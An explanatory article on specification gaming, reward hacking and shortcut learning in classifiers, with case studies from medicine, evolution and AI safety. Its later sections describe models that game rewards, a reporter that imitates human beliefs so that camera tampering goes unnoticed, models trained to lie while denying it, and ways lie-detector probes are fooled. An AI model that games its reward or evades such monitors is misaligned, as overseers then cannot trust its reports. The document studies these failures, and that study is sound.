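# Specification Gaming and Reward Hacking in Learned Classifiers

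## What does it mean for a classifier to game its specification?

A system games its specification when it meets the literal objective without producing the result its designers wanted. The best-known cases come from simulated robots and video games, where a program scores points in some absurd way. It also happens in classifiers, which are programs that assign an input to a category or give the probability that it belongs there. Spam filters and tumour detectors are classifiers, and so are many of the models companies use to grade other models' output. A learned classifier gets its rule from examples, and it can score well on those examples for reasons that have nothing to do with spam or tumours.

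### How a classifier learns

Suppose a hospital wants software that looks at a photograph of a mole and estimates the chance of melanoma, a skin cancer. The developers collect photographs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and attach a label $y_i$ to each, "melanoma" or "benign". The classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers, its parameters $\theta$, which turns a photograph $x$ into a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for each label. The developers also choose a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse. A common choice is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the recorded label:

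$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

A photograph labelled "melanoma" adds about 0.1 to the sum if the classifier gives melanoma a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gives 0.1. Training lowers $L$ through many small changes to $\theta$. The developers then measure accuracy on labelled photographs they kept out of training. A classifier that had only memorised its training photographs would fail this held-out test.

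A classifier's training objective does not directly include what its developers want. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of developers who want a model that classifies any image correctly but ask for one that misclassifies as few as possible of a given set of labelled images. They distinguish the ideal specification (what the designers want) from the design specification (the objective they put into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system turns out to do in use). Testing on held-out images closes only part of this gap, because those images usually come from the same collection as the training images, with labels from the same source. When they do, a label that measures the wrong thing is wrong in both sets, and an accidental clue that works in training also works in the test.

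Reinforcement learning replaces the label with a reward. The model produces an output, a program or a person scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The designers then have to express their intention through the score.

### Clever Hans

The standard illustration is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in Germany in the early twentieth century. His owner, a mathematics teacher named Wilhelm von Osten, asked a question and Hans tapped out the answer with a hoof. In 1904 a commission of thirteen, including a circus manager and the director of the Berlin zoo, looked for tricks and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions. Hans answered 50 of 56 questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 2 of 35 when he could not, and he failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Questioners tensed as the taps approached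 the right number and relaxed when the count reached it, and Hans stopped tapping when he saw them relax.

Von Osten wanted Hans to do arithmetic, but he could only check whether Hans stopped tapping at the right number. Hans could pass this check by watching the questioner whenever somebody in view knew the answer. Nobody had cheated, and the answers von Osten accepted as correct were correct. Pfungst's evidence was incomplete because he showed that the performance collapsed without the cue, but never managed to steer Hans to wrong answers by giving the cue on purpose.

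### The terms, and where usage differs

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) define the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In one of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. They blame the task description, since the learning algorithm worked correctly.

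Reward hacking is specification gaming in which the measured reward rises while what the designers care about falls or stays the same. Many writers treat the two terms as synonyms, but this narrower sense of reward hacking is more useful when discussing classifiers, because most of them learn from labels rather than rewards.

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data, is not part of what the designers want the classifier to judge, and can fail elsewhere. Hans used a shortcut in this sense. Krakovna and colleagues use the word more loosely, to mean an agent's easy route to reward.

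Goal misgeneralization is a newer term, which Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, apply to a model that receives correct feedback throughout training but behaves in new situations as though it had a different goal. Training selects parameters by their score on the training data, and models with two different settings, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, can both score well there but behave differently on other inputs. Which setting training produces depends on the learning method's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random starting values. In their running example, an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed the bot and kept receiving penalties. To exclude models that simply break, Shah and colleagues also require that the model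 still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, which they take to mean that a little further tuning would bring out the ability.

Whether a classifier that relies on a shortcut is gaming its specification or misgeneralizing depends on how broadly "specification" is defined, and usage is unsettled even among overlapping groups of researchers. In 2020 Krakovna and colleagues used "task specification" broadly enough to include the training environment as well as the reward. On that reading, a data set with an accidental clue in it is a faulty specification. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) described systems that game their specification as "exploiting a poor choice of what they are rewarded for", which excludes the case where every label is right. The broad reading suits classifiers better because a classifier's examples are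 nearly the whole of its specification, and a developer who checks only the labels can miss an accidental clue in the inputs.

### Mushrooms and rulers

Victoria Krakovna has kept a public list of specification gaming examples since 2018, and by 2020 it had about 60 entries. Most concern robots and game-playing programs. Hackaday's article about the list, *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System*, describes two classifiers. One was supposed to tell edible mushrooms from toxic ones but relied on the order in which they appeared, because the two kinds alternated. The other, a model for skin cancer, rated lesions as more likely malignant when the photograph included a ruler.

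The mushroom story comes from *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015). *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from researchers who breed programs by mutation and selection, gives the fullest account. The experimenters presented simulated creatures with one food item at a time, rewarding them for eating nutritious items and punishing them for eating poisonous ones. They changed which items were poisonous each generation, so that each creature had to learn this in its own lifetime rather than inherit it. To their surprise, some of the best networks had almost no internal connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Nutritious and poisonous items strictly alternated, so a network could choose correctly by reversing its most recent reward, without identifying the item in front of it.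 This strategy stopped working once the experimenters shuffled the items.

In the published experiment, each creature sees the season's four food items in random order every day, which already prevents the gaming. The gaming therefore seems to belong to an earlier version, and the published findings do not depend on it. Retellings have also introduced errors. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public copy of Krakovna's list, mentions "input images", but the networks in the published study saw no images. Eight of their ten inputs encoded which food item was present, and the other two carried reward and punishment. Hackaday adds that the model proved unreliable in the real world, but the experiment was entirely simulated. Without these errors, the story is that the networks used a clue in the order of the data, which the experimenters had not thought to check. They could use it only because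 they carried something over from one item to the next. A trained classifier that judges each photograph separately has no access to the order.

The ruler case is less well documented. Hackaday reports it second-hand, and the public copy of the list, which has entries from as late as 2021, does not include it. The usual explanation is that doctors measure the lesions that worry them, so rulers and cancer appear together in the photographs.

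*Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021) provides firmer evidence that marks of this kind can mislead a working product. The researchers took images of 130 skin lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas), digitally added scale bars from different manufacturers to make six further sets, and ran all the images through a melanoma classifier that was already on the market. Without a scale bar, the classifier correctly cleared 87.9% of the benign moles. Four of the six bars cut that share to between 43.9% and zero, the latter meaning that the classifier flagged every benign mole as a suspected melanoma. The detection rate for real melanomas did not change significantly.

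Since the lesions were the same in every set, the bars must have caused the change, but it is less clear why. The ruler explanation predicts false alarms like these, since a classifier that had learned to associate bars with melanoma would produce them. But a classifier trained on few images with bars might also produce them because the shape was unfamiliar.

The study also measured the area under the ROC curve, which reflects how reliably the classifier ranks melanomas above moles, regardless of the cut-off for an alarm. Only two bars reduced it significantly, so with at least two of the four harmful bars, the scores seem to have shifted upwards while the ranking largely held, although 23 melanomas are too few to be sure. That classifier could still tell moles from melanomas, which is the sort of retained ability that Shah and colleagues require for goal misgeneralization. The food-sorting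 networks had very few connections, so they probably had no such ability to retain.

### Can something that takes no actions game anything?

An obvious objection is that "gaming", applied to a classifier, is just a colourful word for error. Unlike a robot arm that flips a block, a classifier only receives an input and returns a number. It doesn't explore or have a stake in its score, and its parameters no longer change after training.

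But the search takes place during training, when the algorithm repeatedly adjusts the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. Any regularity in the data that lowers it easily will shape the result, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Rudner and Toner therefore attribute the gaming to the learning algorithm. Some classic cases also involve no clever actions. In 1994 Karl Sims bred virtual creatures for average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds, hoping for legs or snake-like motion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recounts that he got tall, rigid bodies that fell over. Like a melanoma classifier, these creatures had no plan. Selection kept them because falling over scored well and was easier to evolve than walking. Shah and colleagues' definition likewise does not require a model to represent a goal internally or to have any "desire" to pursue it.

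The objection is right that in ordinary training from labels, the examples are fixed and the classifier's outputs don't affect later ones, so it can exploit only what its inputs already contain. But those inputs may contain more than the developers suppose. One entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, based on a comment in an online forum, describes an evolved image classifier that used timing to infer the labels from where the images were stored on the hard drive.

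Gaming differs from plain error because it combines a high score on the classifier's objective with failure at the intended task, whereas a poor classifier does badly on both. Whether a high-scoring solution counts as gaming depends on what the designers intended. If doctors do measure the lesions that worry them, a ruler is decent evidence about which photographs in a clinic's archive show cancer. Relying on it counts as a shortcut because the designers wanted a judgement about the skin. Krakovna and colleagues accept that surprising solutions lie on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished expert Go players. They know of no objective way to divide that spectrum.

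### Where exploitation can enter

A classifier can game its specification when its labels don't capture the intended task. Amazon built a tool to rate job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people the company had hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the tool learned to favour applicants who resembled past hires, and it gave lower ratings to résumés with words such as "women's". Even a classifier that matched those labels perfectly would have learned the wrong task, and more labels from the same source would not have helped.

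The labels can also be correct while the features (the information in the inputs) include a cue that is easier to learn than the intended distinction. The alternating food items and the ruler are both cases of this. Examples where the cue and the correct label disagree would expose the problem, but the training data may contain few or none.

A classifier trained with reinforcement learning can also game its reward. For example, a language model might write out its reasoning and then give a verdict, which a program rewards if it passes a check. Training can then reinforce anything in the model's output that affects the reward, not just the label. An extreme case of gaming a score comes from GenProg, a system that repairs software by evolution. In one experiment, its candidate programs earned fitness when their output matched target files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code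 then awarded perfect fitness to that candidate and its peers.

A classifier can also supply the reward for another model, as the reward models behind many chatbots do. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes a robot that was meant to push a green object onto a red marker. Its designers trained a classifier to distinguish images of the finished task from other images, and used its probability of success as the reward. The robot learned to move its arm in a peculiar way that raised the probability to 1.0 without completing the task. The classifier's training had not covered this kind of failure.

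In each of these cases, a training process does the searching and nobody wants the wrong answer. In evasion, a person deliberately searches for an input that a trained classifier will get wrong, as when a spammer misspells a word to get a message past a filter. Strategic classification is the study of the related case in which people change their features, at some expense or effort, to get a favourable decision. The robot is the closest of the earlier cases to evasion, because it too worked on the inputs of a finished classifier, though nobody intended to deceive. Evasion doesn't require mistaken labels or accidental clues in the training data, but it can exploit either. Someone who pasted the most misleading of Winkler and colleagues' scale bars onto a picture of a harmless mole to get a melanoma diagnosis would be exploiting the same sensitivity that a clinic might trigger accidentally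 by leaving the bar in the frame.

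## What goes wrong when the label is a stand-in for the thing that matters?

Designers often can't train a classifier on the thing they care about because nobody recorded it. A hospital, for example, has billing records but no record of how much care each patient needs. A proxy label is a recorded quantity used as the training label in place of the one that matters. Even a classifier that perfectly predicts a proxy label, such as the past hiring decisions behind Amazon's résumé tool, can fail at the intended task.

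### Equal need, unequal bills

Suppose two patients are equally ill, and each needs $10,000 of care next year. The first gets all of it, but the second lives far from a clinic and gets only 70%, so their bills come to $10,000 and $7,000. If the hospital offers extra nursing support to anyone whose predicted cost is above $8,000, a model that predicts cost perfectly will select only the first patient.

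If $H$ is a patient's need in dollars, $a$ the share of it that the patient can get treated and $C$ the cost, then $C = aH$. The rule $C > 8{,}000$ is therefore the same as $H > 8{,}000/a$. A patient who can get all of their need treated ($a = 1$) qualifies with a need above \$8,000, but a patient who can get only 70% of it treated ($a = 0.7$) must have a need above about \$11,430, or 43% more.

A better predictor of cost can make this worse. Suppose the two kinds of patient are equally common, and a model uses data on how ill patients are but nothing related to their access to care. It predicts the average, $8,500, for both patients and selects both. Adding information about access brings the predictions closer to the actual bills, but the second patient loses the support.

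### The health-cost algorithm

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product at a large academic hospital. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict patients' total medical costs from the previous year's insurance claims, leaving out race. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

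Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Counting diagnoses could understate illness among people who see doctors less, but the researchers also had laboratory results and blood pressure readings, and these too showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

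The product was close to unbiased as a predictor of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The gap in health arose because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. To explain the lower spending, the researchers rely on earlier work about barriers such as transport and inflexible jobs, and about distrust and discrimination in medicine. Their own data do not show how much each of these contributes.

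They then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label, and looked at the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest:

| Training label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
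| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though all three labels look defensible and each model predicts the other two outcomes reasonably well. Overall accuracy would have done little to reveal this difference.

A separate simulation replaced healthier White patients above the original product's cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap in health closed. This raised the Black share of patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%, a much larger increase than retraining produced. One likely reason is that the simulation used illnesses that had already been recorded, whereas a model has to predict them.

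The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with no change to the inputs or the training method. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias, though it doesn't show whether patients' health improved. Leaving the final decision to doctors reduced the bias far less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked at random among patients with similar scores.

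### Deaths that treatment prevented

A label can also be recorded without error and still measure the wrong thing. In the 1990s, a project on pneumonia aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount that one system in the project learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than average.

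The label was death under the care that patients had received. For the decision about admission, doctors needed the chance of death without hospital care:

$$P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{usual care}) \neq P(\text{death} \mid x,\ \text{treated at home})$$

A classifier that learned to predict the recorded outcomes perfectly would recommend sending asthmatic patients home, which would remove the intensive care that had made them look safe. A held-out test can't reveal the mistake because the asthmatic patients in the test set also received intensive care.

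Neural networks were the project's most accurate models. On one data set they reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that gives each feature a single weight. The researchers still chose logistic regression. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see the weight and change it. They could have repaired the networks for asthma too, but they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns they had no way to detect, for example about pregnant women, who might also have received more aggressive treatment.

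Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that remained readable because it adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few for pairs of features. Using data on 14,199 pneumonia patients, the model again learned the asthma pattern. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, which the researchers suspect has the same explanation. A readable model makes such patterns visible, but someone still has to decide which of them are false. That was easy for asthma, but for chest pain the researchers call for further investigation before anyone edits the model.

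### Choosing and testing a proxy

The usual checks on a measurement may not catch a bad proxy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that cost would have passed a conventional evaluation as a reliable, well-measured quantity. Obermeyer and colleagues' figures support this, since cost was easy to predict and the predictions were about equally accurate for both groups.

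*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) introduces AEquity, a metric based on how learnable each group's data are, which can be used to compare candidate labels before building the final model. With total cost as the label, Black and White patients in the high-risk group differed by 0.47 on this metric. With active chronic conditions, the difference was not distinguishable from zero (the 95% interval ran from −0.04 to 0.16). Active chronic conditions are therefore the better label by this metric, which is consistent with Obermeyer and colleagues' experiments. Among lower-risk patients, however, the racial differences remained significant with every label, so a label that works at one risk cut-off may not work at another.

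Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a test for a finished model. The evaluator names one or more acceptable proxies $Y_1, \dots, Y_M$ and an outcome $\tilde{Y}$ that the model should not be predicting, such as race. The model $\hat{f}$ passes if the data show that its expected loss $\ell$ is higher on the forbidden outcome than on every acceptable one:

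$$E[\ell(\tilde{Y}, \hat{f}(X))] > E[\ell(Y_j, \hat{f}(X))] \quad \text{for all } j$$

The test first adjusts the predictions separately to each outcome, so that a difference in how common the outcomes are doesn't decide the result. In an admissions example, the model passed for gender but not for race. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the test may have missed a real difference.

Coston's test addresses cases where a model has learned to recognise a group. It is less suited to the health-cost problem, because a cost predictor can understate Black patients' needs without being any good at identifying who is Black. Such a predictor could pass the test with cost as the acceptable proxy and race as the forbidden one. In the pneumonia project, the test would have been hard to apply because the data contained no acceptable proxy for what would have happened to asthmatic patients at home.

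Designers can also change the features a model receives. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) describes experiments that combined biased labels with features that revealed group membership to different degrees. Where the features revealed a lot, unfairness rose steeply as the labels became more biased. In the two data sets where they revealed little, even the maximum label bias made no significant difference. Similarly, the crude model in the two-patient example treated both patients alike because it couldn't distinguish them. The health-cost product shows that leaving out race is not enough to produce this effect, because past bills and diagnoses also carry information about access.

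*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) applies a related idea to university admissions. It replaces the raw application with hundreds of specific items on topics such as coursework, work experience and recommendation letters. Restricting the model to relevant items is meant to reduce its opportunity to reproduce the bias in past decisions. Whoever writes the items must then decide what is relevant, and an item can itself reflect unequal opportunity.

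### Labels that record a belief

When a person labels an answer as true, the label records what that person believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Alignment Research Center, 2021) that a model trained on such labels may learn what people would say instead of what is true.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imaginary vault with a diamond in it. A model takes a camera's view of the room and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will show afterwards. A search program then looks for plans whose predicted video looks good to people. Some plans are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might tamper with the camera so that it shows a diamond that is no longer there. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the tampering in its internal calculations. The designers therefore add a "reporter", an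 extra output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

The reporter can be trained only on scenes where people are sure of the answer. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on these scenes. A "direct translator" reports where the model's calculations place the diamond. A "human simulator" predicts what a person who saw the video would conclude, and gives that answer.

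Let $z(x)$ be the true answer for scene $x$ and $h(x)$ the answer a person would give. In the training scenes $h(x) = z(x)$, so the direct translator and the human simulator have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the tampering is invisible to people, which is when the designers need the reporter. Adding harder scenes with human labels doesn't help, because whenever people get one wrong, the label raises the direct translator's loss but not the human simulator's.

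Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they do not claim that the human simulator is the likely result. They even find it plausible that direct translation is the most natural thing for a reporter to learn. Which one the reporter learns depends largely on which is simpler. If the model's internal concepts are very unlike ours, translating them may be harder than imitating a person.

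The designers could try to penalise the human simulator. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the report, describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictive model's internal state. The counterexample is a reporter that uses this state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that would fit the video. Its answers vary as required but are no more truthful.

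### Lie detectors trained on staged lies

Research on lie detectors for language models partly tests this argument. Many of these detectors are probes, small classifiers that use a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text) to estimate the probability that its statement is a lie. A typical probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and researchers fit the weights to labelled examples.

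Examples of lies are hard to find. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses a common method, in which the researchers ask a model whether a statement is true and instruct it either to answer truthfully or to deceive. They count a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and got wrong a statement that it otherwise gets right. Every lie in such data follows an instruction to deceive, so a probe could score well by detecting the instruction. To check for this, the researchers also try their probes on other kinds of lie, such as when a model denies knowing an answer when the user has stated a harmful purpose.

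Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive prompts caught at least 96% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of honest ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the alarm threshold. Correcting it reduced the share of deceptive replies caught to 73.2%. This still indicates that the probes detect a real signal, but it doesn't establish what that signal is.

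Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, question whether the staged examples are deception. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve some outcome. In one widely used test, a prompt casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security breach from the president. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro responded with something close to fiction, including a description of the agent's posture and gaze. The test labels this response as dishonest, but the model may be playing a role, much as an actor can speak a false line without trying to fool the audience.

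In another of their cases, a user claimed to be building a biological weapon and demanded a one-letter answer to a multiple-choice question. The model Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then said it was trying to disrupt the user's plan, which is unusual for deception. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, it stuck to this so firmly that they think "lie" is the wrong label for the claim.

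They don't conclude that the detectors fail. A probe trained on staged lies might also detect strategic deception, but nobody can check without trustworthy examples of it.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found more direct evidence that probes learn something other than truth. They tested eight existing probes on examples that separate truth from things that usually accompany it. One set asked for simple sums in a particular format, such as the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", broke the instruction and the false one, "[11]", followed it. A second set made false answers more likely than true ones, and a third gave the model a character who privately held a false belief. Every one of the eight probes failed at least one of these tests.

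Von Klinski and colleagues also collected 8,916 responses from three language models, half of them truthful and half in the voice of characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed to flag the characters' false statements. This result depends partly on their definition of a lie, which includes any statement that contradicts the default assistant's belief, even in role-play. Smith and colleagues would dispute some of those labels. The labels on the sums are harder to dispute, because the correct answer to 7 + 6 doesn't depend on who is speaking.

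Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training models to lie. They built 13 models with hidden behaviours that appear in the models' written reasoning. One set, for instance, assumed that the user was a woman and used feminine forms when translating into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. Detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest replies) between 0.81 and 0.85 on lies that followed from prompts. On the trained liars, it fell to between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A separate language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had selected cases where the reasoning revealed the belief, which favoured this method.

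These results support the general part of Christiano and colleagues' argument. Several rules can fit the same labels, and training often finds one that tracks instructions or likelihood instead of truth. The results don't show that probes learn to simulate human beliefs. Showing this would require questions on which people are wrong and the model has the right answer, whereas these experiments use facts that people can check. More encouragingly, von Klinski and colleagues trained a new probe on elementary facts, including examples where the correct answer conflicted with an instruction, and the probe passed all three of their tests. But they could construct those examples only because they knew both the correct answers and what to separate them from, whereas in the vault nobody can label the tampering that people can't see.

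### When a proxy is good enough

Nearly every useful label is a proxy to some degree, and many work well. Cooney and colleagues find it plausible that a lie detector could be useful as one auditing tool among many, even if it responds to general misbehaviour instead of lying. They call this the "weak hope". They think current methods are far from meeting the "strong hope", which is that a detector could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model doesn't believe it has a particular goal.

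How good a proxy must be also depends on how its errors are distributed. Suppose the recorded label is $C = H + e$, where $H$ is the quantity of interest and $e$ is the error. A model that predicts $C$ from features $x$ as well as possible learns

$$E[C \mid x] = E[H \mid x] + E[e \mid x]$$

If the label's average error is the same for every set of features $x$, the model ranks everyone as it would with the right label. Random mistakes then mostly mean the model needs more data. If the error varies with something the features reveal, as it did with access to care, the model will learn the error more precisely with more data.

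*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) warns that labels can be more than 90% accurate and still distort a later analysis. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents belong to some category, and the labels are right 90% of the time for members and non-members alike. The labels correctly mark 90 members but also mark 90 of the other 900 documents, so half of the marked documents don't belong. The paper's remedy combines at least three imperfect labels for each item, for example from different language models. This can't correct a mistake that all the labels share, as three measures of spending would in the hospital case.

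The relation between the proxy and the target also has to hold once the classifier is in use. Death was a fair guide to the danger of pneumonia as long as asthmatic patients kept going to intensive care, but the classifier was meant to change who went to hospital. Someone must also be able to check the proxy where it might fail. Obermeyer and colleagues could do this because they had medical records as well as bills. Cooney and colleagues point out that for lie detectors the check is partly circular. Researchers must establish what the model believes before they can label a statement as a lie, so their tests can include only lies that some method can already detect.

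## Why do classifiers learn a shortcut when the labels are correct?

Correct labels don't determine which rule a classifier learns, because several rules can produce the same labels on the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task in which a small neural network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could label these pictures correctly in at least three ways, by using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. It learned to use location, so it did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing when location no longer predicted the label.

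Geirhos and colleagues describe the possible rules as nested sets. Only some rules fit the training data, and fewer also pass a held-out test. The rules that pass include both the intended rule and the shortcuts, and only a different kind of data can separate them.

The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over a picture, could not have used location in this way. But designers can rarely rule out every shortcut, because many come from ordinary regularities, such as cows standing on grass. Collecting more photographs doesn't help much if most of the new cows are also on grass. Unlike a generative classifier, which models what the inputs in each category look like, a standard classifier needs only something that separates the categories, so it can ignore most of a cow's features.

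### Equally good in testing, different in use

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training pipeline underspecified when it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data. If $R(f)$ is a model's expected loss on data like the training data, these are the models in

$$\mathcal{F}^* = \{f : R(f) \le R_{\min} + \varepsilon\}$$

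for some small $\varepsilon$. The pipeline selects models only by $R$, so it has no basis for preferring the one in $\mathcal{F}^*$ that uses the intended cue. As in goal misgeneralization, chance can settle the matter.

They distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which the shortcut carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. A surgeon's ink marks around a suspicious mole are an example. The most accurate classifier for such data has to use the shortcut, so removing it lowers accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026) measured this loss for a model that predicts how often one search algorithm will beat another on a given problem. Both algorithms use only the order of the values they find, so stretching the scale of those values doesn't change which one wins. A model with access to the scale explained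 85% of the variation in the original test problems and 23% after stretching. A model restricted to features that stretching can't affect explained 45% in both cases. The restricted model was more dependable, but a test on the original problems alone would have ranked it far lower.

Defects caused by underspecification should vary between training runs, while a structural conflict should produce the same defect every time. D'Amour and colleagues tested for this variation by training 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on the standard test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the standard test was of almost no use in predicting its accuracy on the pixelated images.

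Another of their experiments measured a shortcut directly. They fine-tuned the language model BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, making 100 versions from five pretraining runs. All the versions agreed with human ratings about equally well (correlations of 0.87 to 0.90). The researchers then checked whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as more similar to the same sentence about a man or about a woman. They did the same for other professions and correlated the gap between the two ratings with the share of women in each profession. The correlation ranged from 0.3 in some versions to 0.7 in others.

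Chance therefore affects how strongly a model relies on a shortcut, but it doesn't explain why the correlation was clearly positive throughout that range. If the choice among equally good rules were random, some versions should have ignored gender. Training seems to favour certain cues systematically.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Much of the research on this preference uses Waterbirds, an image data set that Shiori Sagawa and colleagues introduced. The task is to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) describes a version in which 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are in front of water and 95% of the landbirds are in front of land. In the test set, each kind of bird has each background half the time. The labels are correct, and the bird alone determines them.

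Bird and background together define four groups of images. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy in whichever group the classifier does worst:

$$\min_{g}\; P(\hat{y}(x) = y \mid x \text{ in group } g)$$

Suppose one classifier looks only at the background, while another looks at the bird and is right 90% of the time in every group. On held-out images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds as the training set, the background classifier is 95% accurate and the bird classifier is 90% accurate, so developers who choose by average accuracy would choose the background classifier. But it gets every waterbird on land and every landbird on water wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, compared with 90% for the bird classifier. To calculate worst-group accuracy, developers need to know the background of each test image, which means somebody must already have suspected the shortcut.

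### Predictive cues and available cues

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties of a cue. Its predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label, which they measure as the share of cases it gets right by itself. Its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. The researchers varied availability by making one cue numerically larger than the other, or by passing a cue through layers of transformation that a network would have to undo.

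In one experiment, the core cue predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut was 64 times as large. Neural networks relied on the shortcut more than the statistically best classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks. The researchers found the same effect in an image classifier trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two cues. It favoured the shortcut when the shortcut's shape was larger, even though the shortcut was less reliable.

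They then trained a classifier on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird predicted the label correctly 99% of the time and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell much further than it would have for the best possible classifier. Enlarging the bird, blanking out patches of background or removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on these images. Backgrounds fill most of a photograph, which probably explains much of their advantage.

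### One step of logistic regression

A small calculation shows how availability can outweigh predictivity. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The core cue is $x_c = y$, so it has size 1 and is always right. The shortcut $x_s$ has size 3, and its sign matches the label in 95% of cases. Logistic regression gives each cue a weight and adds them up:

$$f(x) = w_c x_c + w_s x_s$$

A positive score means $+1$ and a negative score means $-1$. The loss on an example is $\log(1 + e^{-y f(x)})$, and training changes each weight in proportion to

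$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{1 + e^{\,y f(x)}}\; y\, x_j\right]$$

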